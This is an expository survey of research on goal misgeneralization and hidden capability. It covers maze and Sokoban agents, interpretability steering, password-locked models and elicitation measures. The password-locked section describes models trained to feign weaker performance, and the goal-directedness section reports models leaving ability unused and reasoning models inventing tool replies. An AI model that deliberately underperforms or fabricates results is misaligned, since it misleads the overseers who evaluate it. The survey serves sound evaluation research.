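Researchers have called some failures goal misgeneralization without much evidence that the agent retained its skill. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024) presents SYMPOL, a method for training policies as decision trees, which are branching series of yes-or-no tests that a person can read. The paper demonstrates SYMPOL on DistShift, a small grid game in which the agent must reach a goal square without stepping into lava. In training, the goal is always in the top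 right corner and the lava never moves.

The trained agent solved this layout consistently, with an average reward of 0.939. The researchers read its tree and found only two habits. The agent kept an empty space on its left, which in practice meant following a wall, and it avoided stepping into lava but had not learned to go round it. When they moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck. They present this as a case study in detecting goal misgeneralization, and *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (Marton, 2026) includes the case under the same label.

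The researchers' own definition requires the agent to have learned robust skills, but the case study does not establish that it did. Training on a single fixed layout puts little pressure on an agent to learn to navigate in general. They report that the agent gets stuck after the shift, but they give no measure of how well it moved and no score for a proxy goal such as reaching the top right corner. The agent may have kept its ability to avoid lava, which is a skill of sorts, but an agent that stood still would avoid lava too.

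"Stuck" is also ambiguous, since the CoinRun agent, which stays at the wall, is in a sense stuck too. The label would be more reasonable if the DistShift agent had travelled efficiently to the old corner and stopped there. A better test would move only the goal and leave the lava in place, because when both move, either change could cause a failure. On the published evidence, the case looks more like a capability failure, in which a rule that suited one layout stopped working in others.

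The readable tree still helps with the question that the attribution maps left open. The researchers describe the original rule as containing nothing about seeking the goal. When they retrained the agent on randomised layouts, the new tree identified the goal square and moved the agent into it, and the agent solved the new layouts. This shows that a decision tree can learn the task, but not that the first agent had any unused ability to do it.

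### Agents to compare with

A reference agent is an extra agent used for comparison. One way to make one is to retrain an agent on new layouts. A random agent is the easiest kind to make, and it shows how much an agent would achieve with no skill and no goal.

An agent trained directly on the shifted levels shows how much is achievable there. If it also does badly, the levels may be unsolvable or too hard for that kind of network, and the original agent's low score is weak evidence of anything. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use agents trained only on distinguishing levels as this kind of reference. A high score from the reference agent rules out an impossible task, but it doesn't show that the original agent had the necessary skills, because some of the reference agent's advantage may be extra skill gained by practising on those levels.

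An agent trained on somewhat more varied levels, which still leave out most of the test situations, largely avoids this problem. In Shah and colleagues' version of CoinRun, agents trained with coins only in the last fifth of the level later collected them anywhere. They had never practised fetching coins from the middle, so doing that can't require much skill beyond what ordinary levels teach. This makes it more likely that the original agent lacked the right goal, or the ability to recognise coins, than that it lacked the ability to reach them. The 100-step agents in Monster Gridworld served the same purpose, because they had never played 200-step episodes but behaved like agents trained on them.

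A training method can also supply the variety. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that one adversarial training method could prevent misgeneralization even when the original mix contained no distinguishing levels, as long as the method could create some by editing ordinary ones.

Testing a reference agent cannot replace measuring the original agent's skill directly. Two networks can differ in perception, movement skill and the goals they pursue, and any of these could explain a difference between their scores.

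### Runs and seeds that go missing

The simplest safeguard against misleading exclusions is to report the number of excluded runs and work out how much they could matter. If $k$ of $N$ counted runs show the behaviour and the experimenter excluded another $m$, the share among all the runs lies between

$$\frac{k}{N+m}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{k+m}{N+m}$$

In the experiment with the yellow gem and the red line, the agent went to the gem in 89% of 102 runs, or about 91. If Langosco and colleagues had excluded another 50 runs from that count, the agent could have gone to the gem in anywhere from 60% to 93% of all 152 runs. This range matters only if someone reads the 89% as a success rate rather than a preference.

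Shah and colleagues dropped the best and worst of ten agents for each training length in Monster Gridworld, which makes the averages steadier but discards the agents most likely to have failed in an unusual way. In CoinRun, they kept the network from the point in each training run where its average reward was highest. This suits a study of what competent agents pursue, but it would tend to understate how often training produces an incompetent one.

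It can also be unclear what an experiment's "seeds" sampled. The 100 seeds per pairing in the sphere experiment seem to vary the test episodes of one trained agent. They make the estimate of that agent's average score more certain, but they don't show whether another agent trained the same way would also follow the anti-expert.

Detecting rare behaviours requires training many agents. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found behaviours that occurred in only one of 512 agents. If one training run in 500 produces a certain behaviour, an experimenter who trains ten agents has about a 2% chance of seeing it, and would need about 1,500 agents for a 95% chance. Training that many would take 60,000 processor hours in the original maze, where each agent takes about 40 hours on a graphics processor, and 1,000 hours in their simplified maze, where each takes about 40 minutes.

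## Could the system still do the intended task?

A mouse that runs straight to the empty corner of a maze has shown that it can navigate the maze, but not that it could have fetched the cheese. Shah and colleagues' criterion requires that the agent be able to do the intended task, so an experimenter has to look for an ability the agent may have but isn't using.

Cognitive scientists have a similar problem with people. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax*, the linguist Noam Chomsky separated competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, the speaker's actual use of it. A tired speaker makes grammatical mistakes without having forgotten the grammar. Nobody can observe competence directly, so researchers change the conditions and see whether performance improves. For example, a child who fails a task with long instructions may pass it with short ones.

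AI researchers have taken up the distinction. *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (2024) cites Chomsky's book and work on competence in child language, and *Agentic Large Language Models*, a 2026 textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, has a section on the distinction. The AI counterpart of giving shorter instructions is *elicitation*, which means bringing out an ability the system has but does not show. The usual methods are prompting, brief fine-tuning (a little extra training) and steering the system's internal activity.

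### Racing a fresh agent

Under Shah and colleagues' quick-tuning definition of capability, the tuning has to be quick relative to learning the task from scratch. This tuning can involve rewriting a prompt or fine-tuning on a small amount of data. They consider a model's behaviour consistent with a goal if the model does the corresponding task well without any tuning. Every goal of this kind is therefore also a capability, but a model can have many capabilities that aren't currently goals in this sense.

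The comparison with learning from scratch suggests an experiment. Take the mouse that goes to the corner and a fresh network of the same design with random weights. Train both on mazes with the cheese in random places, using the same algorithm and settings, and test them at intervals on new mazes. If $N_{\text{tuned}}$ and $N_{\text{fresh}}$ are the numbers of training steps they need to collect, say, 90% of the reachable cheese, the first mouse's head start is

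$$H=\frac{N_{\text{fresh}}}{N_{\text{tuned}}}$$

If the fresh mouse needs 100 million steps and the corner mouse needs 2 million, $H$ is 50. But the fresh mouse had to learn to walk through mazes as well as to look for cheese, and the corner mouse could already walk through mazes, so this ratio alone doesn't show that the corner mouse knew anything about cheese. It would help to test a third mouse that learned to reach the corner in mazes that never contained cheese. If it also needs 2 million steps, the corner mouse's experience with cheese gave it no advantage. If it needs 20 million, the corner mouse probably knew something about cheese already.

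Reinforcement learning could understate what a mouse can already do, because the mouse gets no reward until it touches the cheese. A mouse that always goes to the corner may rarely touch cheese anywhere else, so its learning curve could stay flat for a long time even if its network can recognise cheese and walk to it. Training both mice on recorded routes to the cheese avoids this problem. Even then, success after tuning wouldn't mean that the proxy goal was gone, since maze agents trained on a second goal still favoured features of their first.

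The definition sets no threshold for "quickly", and real differences can be modest. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) followed language models as they learned the identifiers of terms in a medical vocabulary. Early learning ran at 21.1% per epoch (one pass through the training data) for terms the model already had latent knowledge of, compared with 9.7% for the others. Learning levelled off by epoch 10 for the first group but continued through epoch 20 for the second. These curves clearly differ, but when only two mice are compared, a twofold difference could also come from a lucky random seed. The experimenter should run each mouse several times and report the whole curves.

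### Three weights for booking a flight

One of Shah and colleagues' examples is so simple that an experimenter can change the system's goal by hand. An assistant books flights for a user called Alice after seeing two of her past choices. It gives each flight the score

$$\theta_{\text{cost}}\,c+\theta_{\text{stops}}\,s+\theta_{\text{night}}\,n$$

and books the one with the highest score. Here $c$ is the cost, $s$ is the number of stops, and $n$ is 1 for a night flight and 0 otherwise. Alice's true weights are $[-1,-5,-3]$, so she dislikes high fares, stops and night flights. The assistant searches for weights that reproduce her choices and happens to settle on $[1,-5,2]$. The table gives the scores under both sets of weights, with an invented test choice at the end.

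| Choice | Flight | Score, Alice's weights | Score, assistant's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training 1 | Cost 7, non-stop, night | **−10** | **9** |
| | Cost 4, one stop, night | −12 | 1 |
| | Cost 8, one stop, day | −13 | 3 |
| Training 2 | Cost 8, non-stop, night | **−11** | **10** |
| | Cost 5, one stop, night | −13 | 2 |
| | Cost 7, one stop, day | −12 | 2 |
| Invented test | Cost 4, non-stop, day | **−4** | 4 |
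| | Cost 9, non-stop, night | −12 | **11** |

The two sets of weights agree in training because Alice's flight was the only non-stop one each time. Her choices require only that

$$3\theta_{\text{cost}}\ge\theta_{\text{stops}},\qquad \theta_{\text{night}}-\theta_{\text{cost}}\ge\theta_{\text{stops}},\qquad \theta_{\text{night}}+\theta_{\text{cost}}\ge\theta_{\text{stops}}$$

With $\theta_{\text{stops}}=-5$, an assistant can easily meet these conditions and still like high fares and night flights. Both flights in the invented test are non-stop, so the assistant chooses by its other preferences and books the expensive night flight. In Shah and colleagues' own test, it also books the worst available flight by Alice's standards.

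To find out what the assistant could have done, Shah and colleagues assume that setting its three weights directly counts as quick tuning. With weights of $[-1,-5,-3]$, it books as Alice would, so it was capable of the intended task and the failure is goal misgeneralization. With $[1,0,0]$, it always picks the most expensive flight. But no setting makes it choose the trip with the fewest daytime flights, because it has no feature that counts them. In this system, the weights are the goal and the features limit the capabilities. A neural network has no such clean division, and they call the question of what counts as quick tuning "thorny".

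Alice could also correct the assistant with an example. If she picks the cheap day flight in the invented test, the weights must satisfy $-5\theta_{\text{cost}}\ge\theta_{\text{night}}$. Her weights do ($5\ge-3$), but the assistant's don't ($-5\ge2$ is false). One choice is enough to rule out the wrong goal because the assistant only has to choose among goals it can already represent, but that choice doesn't identify the right goal.

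### "What's 6?"

With a language model, the tuning can be a change to the prompt. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, ten example dialogues, each about an expression with exactly two unknowns, such as $x+y-3$. In each dialogue, the computer asked the user for the value of each unknown and then gave the answer.

Gopher correctly handled expressions with one or three unknowns, asking for each value and then answering. But when there were no unknowns, it asked a redundant question. Given $6+2$, it asked "What's 6?", although its prompt instructions were to give the value of the expression once it knew all the variables. Its behaviour fits the goal of asking at least one question before answering, and that goal also fits all ten examples.

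When the user replied that 6 was 6, Gopher gave the right answer, 8. The reply contained no new information, so Gopher could evidently do the sum. Its mistake was not answering straight away, and the dialogue doesn't show that it could have. An experimenter could test this by adding an example with no unknowns to the prompt and then asking about a different sum. If Gopher then answered immediately, it would count as capable of the whole task, since changing the prompt is a form of quick tuning.

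### Finding the cheese inside the network

Mini and colleagues looked for signs of the cheese's location in the internal activity of the maze-solving network trained with cheese always in the top right 5 by 5 squares. About halfway through the network, there are 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of numbers that roughly matches the maze's layout. By inspecting them visually, the researchers found 11 channels whose activity tracked the cheese.

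They then checked whether the network used these channels. While it processed one maze, they replaced the values of the 11 channels with those from another maze. Across 200 mazes, this changed the most likely move at the fork 40% of the time when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and 11% of the time when it was in the same place. The channels therefore seem to influence the agent mainly through the location of the cheese, although the 11% suggests that they also carry some other information.

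The researchers could also redirect the agent by setting just one of that layer's 32,768 numbers, in a single channel, to a high value. This often made the agent go to the corresponding part of the maze and ignore the real cheese. To measure the effect, they removed the cheese from 13-by-13 mazes and took the geometric mean of the move probabilities along the direct path to each target. The average over all squares was 0.647 for the single-channel edit and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. These figures are per-step averages, not arrival rates. An agent that takes each correct step with probability 0.647 has only about a 1% chance of following a ten-step path without deviating.

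These results are good evidence that the agent could still perceive cheese after the shift, since the channels tracked cheese outside the region where it was placed during training. So when this agent passes up the cheese, it probably isn't because it fails to see it. The edits also show that the agent can navigate to targets other than the corner, but they worked less well the further the target was from the path to the corner. The agent may have been only weakly attracted to distant targets, or it may have been unable to find its way to them. Real cheese attracted the agent more strongly than the edits did, so Mini and colleagues must have missed some of the circuits involved.

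They also tried adding and subtracting a "cheese vector", the difference between the network's activity with and without cheese in the maze. Subtracting it made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Since this agent could fetch cheese, a failed attempt to strengthen a behaviour is weak evidence that the ability is missing. The results don't carry over to the network trained with cheese only in the exact corner, which could succeed without learning what cheese looks like.

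### Plans the agent didn't choose

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans instead of a target. Their agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which it pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8-by-8 grid. It can't pull boxes, so a wrong move can make the puzzle unsolvable.

The researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that read a network's internal activity. For each square, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. These probes did far better than probes that read only the board, which implies that the network represents the agent's future moves. When drawn as arrows, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

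To test whether the agent followed these plans, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which it could walk a short or a long route to the boxes, and another 200 in which it could push one box along a short or a long route. Without intervention, the agent took the short route. They then altered its internal activity to mark the short route as unused and the first step of the long route as planned. They counted a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route.

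| Layer edited | Long walk | Long walk, random probe | Long push | Long push, random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

This is direct evidence of an unused ability, because the agent could carry out a plan it would not have chosen, without any change to its weights. But both routes solved the puzzle, so the experiment changed the agent's plan and not its goal. The corresponding test for an agent that misgeneralizes would be to steer it from the proxy goal to the intended one and see whether it completes the task.

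Probes could also help after a distribution shift. Bush and colleagues show examples of the agent forming plans in levels unlike those in training, including some with extra boxes and some where walls appear or disappear. If a failing agent's arrows still formed workable routes to the wrong squares, it could probably still plan. Arrows that formed no workable route would be harder to interpret, because the shift might have disrupted the probe instead of the plan.

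An edit can also give the agent part of the solution. Bush and colleagues tried steering the agent towards good moves in levels it normally can't solve. Any success there may come partly from the experimenter's knowledge of which moves to encourage.

### Revealing a skill or teaching it

Tuning can also create the ability it is meant to reveal. If a mouse learns to fetch cheese after a thousand lessons, the lessons may have revealed an ability it already had or taught it a new one. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) limits which prompts count as evidence of a capability. A model *exhibits* a capability if it produces good answers across a representative set of inputs, and *possesses* it if some reasonable prompt gets it to do so. Asking a model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but giving it a French–English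 dictionary is not, because the dictionary supplies the ability being tested.

To test whether fine-tuning can recover a hidden ability, researchers trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They knew the ability was present, and tried to recover it without using the password.

A single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving mathematics problems. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred demonstrations. Fine-tuning in one subject often recovered performance in others too, even when each had its own password. Training on the weak model's own answers slightly raised the score on two of the four main tasks. Those answers were poor, so they are unlikely to have taught the model to perform better.

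Reward-based training was less reliable. When the model imitated one that was very bad at mathematics, it produced too few correct solutions for training to reinforce. The mouse that goes to the corner would likewise reach the cheese too rarely for training to reinforce, and an experimenter might wrongly conclude that it can't fetch cheese.

Greenblatt and colleagues added most of their passwords after the models had learned the skill, and such late changes may be superficial. In a smaller experiment, they trained models from scratch with the password in place. Recovering the ability to the same extent then took two to four times as much data, which was still a small amount. This may be closer to the mouse's case, because its habit of going to the corner developed along with its other skills. Greenblatt and colleagues also warn that naturally hidden abilities may be less prominent in a model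 than those researchers deliberately trained and then locked.

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025) tested elicitation on password-locked models made with a new training method. According to a summary of the paper, fine-tuning worked best, showing the model examples or starting its answer for it worked fairly well, and steering its internal activity was not effective. However, steering redirected the maze and Sokoban agents, so its value as a test seems to depend on the system and on how well the researcher understands the system's internal activity.

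Password tests measure only how often tuning fails to reveal an ability the model already has. Measuring how often tuning creates a new ability would require a model known to lack the skill.

### Counting what the lessons supply

One way to distinguish the two is to measure how much information the model takes from its lessons. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, define the measure as

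$$\text{EDL}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell_i-n\,L_{\text{test}}$$

where $\ell_i$ is the model's error on example $i$ just before training on it, and $L_{\text{test}}$ is the final model's average error on new examples. Both are in bits, with fewer bits for better predictions.

Two hypothetical models both start with an error of 8 bits and end at 1 bit after ten examples. The first drops to 1 bit after a single example, so its errors add up to 17 bits and its EDL is 7 bits. The second improves slowly, with errors of 8, 8, 8, 7, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3 and 2 bits, which add up to 58, and its EDL is 48 bits. The two models' scores match both before and after tuning, but the second had to learn much more from the examples.

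Donoway and colleagues report that teaching a model multiplication beforehand made a later multiplication task look like elicitation and cut the information needed by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. When they shuffled the answers at random, EDL fell to nearly zero, as it should when there is nothing general to learn. *Bits That Count* applies the same measure to tasks from arithmetic to multi-step reasoning and finds that elicitation takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a model to reach comparable performance.

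Early gains in training can mislead, however, because a model may improve quickly by learning the required answer format. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend scoring only the answer itself. Their analysis covers training on examples and doesn't yet extend to reinforcement learning, so to apply the analysis to the mouse, an experimenter would have to train it on recorded moves.

Another approach limits how much tuning can change the model. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could recover up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. At 32 bits each, 100 parameters hold at most 400 bytes. That seems too little to store a complex skill, so most of the skill was probably in the model already.

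Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, propose asking whether the original model could practically produce the behaviour at all, given a realistic number of attempts. They point out that even a dramatic gain may only make a rare behaviour common. For training that rewards good answers but penalises drifting from the original model, the ideal result is

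$$q(y)\propto p_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

Here $p_0(y)$ is the original probability of answer $y$, $R(y)$ is its reward, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0 and $\beta$ is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 22,000. A model that was right once in a thousand attempts would then be right about 96% of the time, without producing any answer it couldn't produce before.

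An experimenter could look for such an ability before any tuning. If the system succeeds once in a thousand attempts on average, about 3,000 attempts would give a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. In a maze, the experimenter should count only direct routes, because a mouse can also reach the cheese by wandering.

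## Measuring unused ability in language-model agents

A mouse in a maze gets its goal from training and needs only a few skills. A language-model agent, which acts by writing commands or calling software tools, usually gets its goal from a prompt and has many more skills. It also often fails only partially, for example by building a fairly tall tower when asked for the tallest possible one. Such a case may have no obvious proxy goal to score, but an experimenter can still ask how much of its ability the model used.

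Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, answer this question with a score. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and they want a clumsy agent to get full marks if it does its best. MacDermott and colleagues use the same word for how well a goal predicts behaviour, so a clumsy agent can score low on their measure however hard it tries.

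### A separate ceiling for each model

Their score is

$$\mathrm{GD}=\frac{\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{actual}}]-\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}{\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{able}}]-\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}$$

Here $R_{\text{actual}}$ is the model's return on a task, $R_{\text{random}}$ is the return from random choices, and $R_{\text{able}}$ is the best return that the model's measured abilities allow. This is the normalised score used for games and mazes, except that $R_{\text{able}}$, which is specific to each model, replaces the optimal return. A model that makes full use of its abilities scores 1, and one that performs at chance level scores 0. A score above 1 means that the experimenter underestimated the model's abilities.

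$R_{\text{able}}$ is the difficult quantity to estimate. Everitt and colleagues chose tasks that split naturally into subtasks, tested the model on each subtask separately, and simulated how well it would do on the full task if it performed each subtask as well as it had in isolation.

The tasks take place in a text version of a toy-block world. Each block is between 5 and 10 cm tall. The model can measure a block as often as it likes, but the readings are noisy, with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. In the simplest task, Information Gathering, the model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. The ceiling comes from these steps:

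1. In a separate test, ask the model to work out the height of one block, and record its error. Repeat this with other blocks.
2. Take the true heights of the blocks from one of the tower-building runs, and add to each an error drawn at random from the recorded ones.
3. Pick the two blocks that now look tallest, and add up their true heights.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 10,000 times and average the results.

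The same simulation gives the random baseline by picking two blocks at random.

As an invented example, suppose the blocks are 10, 8 and 6 cm tall. The possible two-block towers are 18, 16 and 14 cm tall, so choosing at random gives an average of 16 cm. Model A's measuring errors are small, and its simulation picks the tallest pair 90% of the time and the middle pair otherwise. In real runs, however, model A builds the 18, 16 and 14 cm towers 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, respectively. Model B is worse at measuring. Its simulation picks the same three pairs 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, and in real runs it builds them 55%, 35% and 10% of the time.

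| Model | Random | Actual | Ceiling from its abilities | Score against the true optimum | GD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16.0 | 17.0 | 17.8 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| B | 16.0 | 16.9 | 17.0 | 0.45 | 0.90 |

Model A builds slightly taller towers, but it leaves much more of its ability unused. Scoring the models against the true optimum would not show this difference.

The ratio becomes unreliable when a model's abilities are barely better than chance. If the ceiling were 16.1 cm, a lucky gain of 1 mm in the average tower would move the score from 0 to 1.

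### Fewer measurements in a larger task

Everitt and colleagues used three other tasks. In Cognitive Effort, the model knows the height of every block and has to divide them all into two towers so that the shorter one is as tall as possible. Separate tests measure how many arrangements it can think of, how accurately it works out their heights, and how well it picks the best one. In Plan and Execute, the model also has to build the towers. Each action has a 20% chance of being replaced by a random one, and a passage from Wikipedia sometimes interrupts the model. In the Combined task, the model also has to measure the blocks first because it isn't given their heights.

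The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, using 30 random seeds for every task and subtask and three, four and five blocks. Most models did not make full use of their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and both scored very high for use of ability in Plan and Execute even though no model did the task perfectly. By contrast, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a specified arrangement when that was the whole task, but did no better than the other models on the larger task.

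The clearest sign of unused ability was that every model took significantly fewer measurements per block when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the only task. Taking fewer measurements makes errors more likely. With blocks of 9 and 8 cm, one reading of each gives the wrong order about 20% of the time, while averaging nine readings of each gives the wrong order less than 1% of the time. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more readings, went ahead without them, and then built a poor pair of towers.

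Language models often get worse as a conversation gets longer, so the length of the larger task might have made them worse at measuring. To check this, Everitt and colleagues led the Gemini models through the subtasks one at a time in a single conversation and then asked them to build the tower. The models generally did better than in the ordinary task, even though the conversation was at least as long. The main exception was Gemini 1.5 Flash, which did worse in long conversations in some settings. Conversation length therefore doesn't fully explain the Gemini models' lost performance. The researchers did not run this check on the OpenAI and Anthropic models.

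Leading a model through the steps also tells it what the steps are, so the improvement could come from help with planning. Everitt and colleagues read the logs and found that the models nearly always had the right approach, which makes that explanation less likely. But in every task except Information Gathering, they had to add a hint that the first arrangement a model thought of might not be the best.

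Encouragement is a mild form of elicitation. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved the towers it built, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. Even with encouragement, it performed far below its simulated ceiling.

### When the ceiling is wrong

The score depends on the assumption that a model uses more of its ability on a small task than on a large one. If it leaves ability unused on both, the separate test understates its ability, so the ceiling is too low and the score is too high.

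Everitt and colleagues treat the number of measurements a model takes in the stand-alone test as another sign of goal-directedness, since each extra measurement brings less benefit than the last. The median number ranked most of the models in roughly the same order as the main score. They take this as support for the score, and it does suggest that the models differ in some stable way. But it also suggests that the less goal-directed models held back in the test meant to measure their ability, so their true scores may be lower than the reported ones.

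A ceiling can also be too low because a larger task gives the model more chances to notice and fix a mistake. The researchers excluded runs that a model failed to finish within a reasonable number of steps, usually around 100. Larger models rarely failed to finish, but smaller ones occasionally did, so the smaller models' scores cover only the runs they completed.

A low score shows that a model left ability unused, but not why. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained their models to keep answers short or finish quickly, and either habit would conflict with careful measuring. To test for such a habit, an experimenter could treat it as a proxy goal and reward finishing quickly. If the model also did well under that reward on new tasks, this would be evidence that it had redirected its skill and not just made little effort.

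Everitt and colleagues ran the tests in March and April 2025 on models that are now several generations old, so the individual scores are a poor guide to current agents. They also tried reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, but these often invented the environment's replies.

### Wrong moves and wrong maps

A model can also fall short because it has misread its surroundings. Arghal and colleagues tried to detect this in GPT-OSS-20B, the language model that walked through text grids to a goal square. Their main measure of its behaviour is *per-action accuracy*, the share of moves in a run that lie on a shortest route from wherever the model then is:

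$$\mathrm{Acc}(\tau)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\mathbf{1}\left[a_t\in\pi^*(s_t)\right]$$

Here $T$ is the number of moves in run $\tau$, and $\pi^*(s_t)$ is the set of best moves from square $s_t$. The bracket equals 1 if the model's move $a_t$ is in that set and 0 otherwise.

This measure gives credit for partial success, but it can be too generous. A model that keeps stepping towards the goal and back scores 50% without ever reaching it. The score from random moves also depends on the grid. It is about 50% in an open grid, where two of the four moves are usually optimal, and 25% in a maze without loops, where only one is.

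Arghal and colleagues ran the model ten times on each of 300 grids, which ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares. Accuracy fell from 100% in open grids to 66.6% in the densest mazes, and from 97.3% in the smallest grids to 78.7% in the largest. This steady decline looks like a limit on skill, especially because reflecting or rotating a grid made no significant difference.

The useless key accounts for only about one move in fifty, because it drew 75% of the model's non-optimal moves but only about 3% of all moves were non-optimal. In the grids with two equally short routes, the key lowered the success rate by about 4 percentage points over roughly 100 pairs of runs, a difference that could easily be chance. The model's preference for the route with the key is less likely to be chance. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games and that the prompt doesn't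 fully suppress this association.

To find out how the model represented the grid, the researchers trained probes on its internal activity just before it began to reason. For each square, a probe predicted whether it held the model, the goal, a wall or open floor. A small neural network got about 70 to 75% of squares right, while a simpler linear probe got only 39.1% right on 11-by-11 grids. The resulting maps were imprecise, but the predicted positions of the model and the goal were, on average, less than two steps from the true ones, even in the largest grids.

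The researchers then worked out the best moves on each decoded map. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on its map. Of the moves that were wrong in the real grid, 57.9% were right on the map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many failures come from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. By this account, the model was heading for the goal but was wrong about its own location or the goal's.

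The 57.9% figure needs a baseline, because a random mistake will sometimes fit a wrong map by chance. In the reverse comparison, reported in an appendix, moves that were wrong on the decoded map were right in the real grid between about 61% and 87% of the time, depending on grid size. So some of the errors in the maps come from the probe, which often missed information the model had. Allowing several possible positions for the model and the goal made the maps fit the model's moves better, but with more positions allowed, almost any move looks reasonable.

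The evidence that the model uses these maps is also weak. Arghal and colleagues replaced the model's internal activity with activity from a grid where the model or the goal was elsewhere. Replacing the activity in a single layer never changed the chosen move in 456 attempts, but replacing it in all layers at once did. In the maze-solving network that Mini and colleagues studied, changing one number could redirect the agent. The information in GPT-OSS-20B seems to be spread across many layers, so reading it from one layer doesn't show that the model's choice depends on that layer.

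All of this work used grids that the model could see in full. When the researchers hid the distant squares, GPT-OSS-20B walked into walls and returned to known dead ends. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a much stronger model, also backtracked needlessly and headed for known dead ends. Both models reasoned mostly about the next step and rarely about where they had already been. The researchers set these partly hidden grids aside because they could not tell whether the failures came from a lack of ability or a lack of goal-directedness.

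### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Running the same task many times provides another clue, because an agent with working skills and a wrong goal should tend to fail in the same way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, split a model's errors into a consistent part, called bias, and an inconsistent part, called variance:

$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance},\qquad \text{error-incoherence}=\frac{\sum_i\text{variance}_i}{\sum_i\text{error}_i}$$

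The sums run over questions or tasks. An error-incoherence of 0 means the model makes the same mistakes every time, and a value near 1 means its mistakes hardly ever repeat. The measure is narrower than coherence across situations because it compares repeated attempts at the same task.

For programming tasks, the researchers record which automatic tests the model's code passes. If it passes a test with probability $p$, the squared bias is $(1-p)^2$, the variance is $p(1-p)$, and the total error is $1-p$. Suppose two models each fail half of ten tests on average. One fails the same five every time, so its error-incoherence is 0. The other passes each test half the time, so its error-incoherence is 0.5. Because the measure describes the kind of errors a model makes and not how many, a third model that passes each test 90% of the time would have an error-incoherence of 0.9, although it is by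 far the most reliable of the three.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 samples per question. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more incoherent their errors became. Hard questions take longer, which could explain this, so the researchers also split the attempts at each question or task at the median length. The longer attempts had more incoherent errors even though both halves had similar average scores.

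Model size had mixed effects. As Qwen3 models grew, their errors became more consistent on easy questions, but on the hardest questions error-incoherence stayed level or rose, and that trend was noisy. In an artificial task, the researchers trained models to imitate a program that steps towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Bias fell faster than variance as these models grew. Hägele and colleagues suggest that the models learned the right objective faster than they learned to follow it over many steps.

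They expect advanced systems' failures at complex tasks to resemble industrial accidents more often than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. High variance is a poor fit for a model that skilfully pursues one outcome, but low variance isn't good evidence of a wrong goal. A model that can't do long division may fail every time, and the bias-variance split would count that as bias. The mouse that pushes against the same wall in every run would also look consistent.

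The split between bias and variance also depends on the target. Suppose a corridor has cheese at position 0 and a corner at position 10, and a mouse stops at 10 on average, with a variance of 1. Measured from the cheese, its error is $10^2+1=101$ and its error-incoherence is about 0.01. Measured from the corner, the same behaviour has an error of 1 and an error-incoherence of 1. To find redirected skill, an experimenter therefore has to propose a proxy goal and check that both the bias relative to that goal and the variance are small.

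Hägele and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. They chose tasks with clear right answers because bias can only be defined relative to a target. They also divide bias into the model's average departure from its training objective and that objective's departure from what the designers intended. Both goal misgeneralization and a consistent lack of skill would count as the first kind of departure. They did not set out to create situations in which pursuing a proxy goal and pursuing the intended goal would lead to different behavior, so their results don't show how models would fail in those situations.

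### Replays of a security incident

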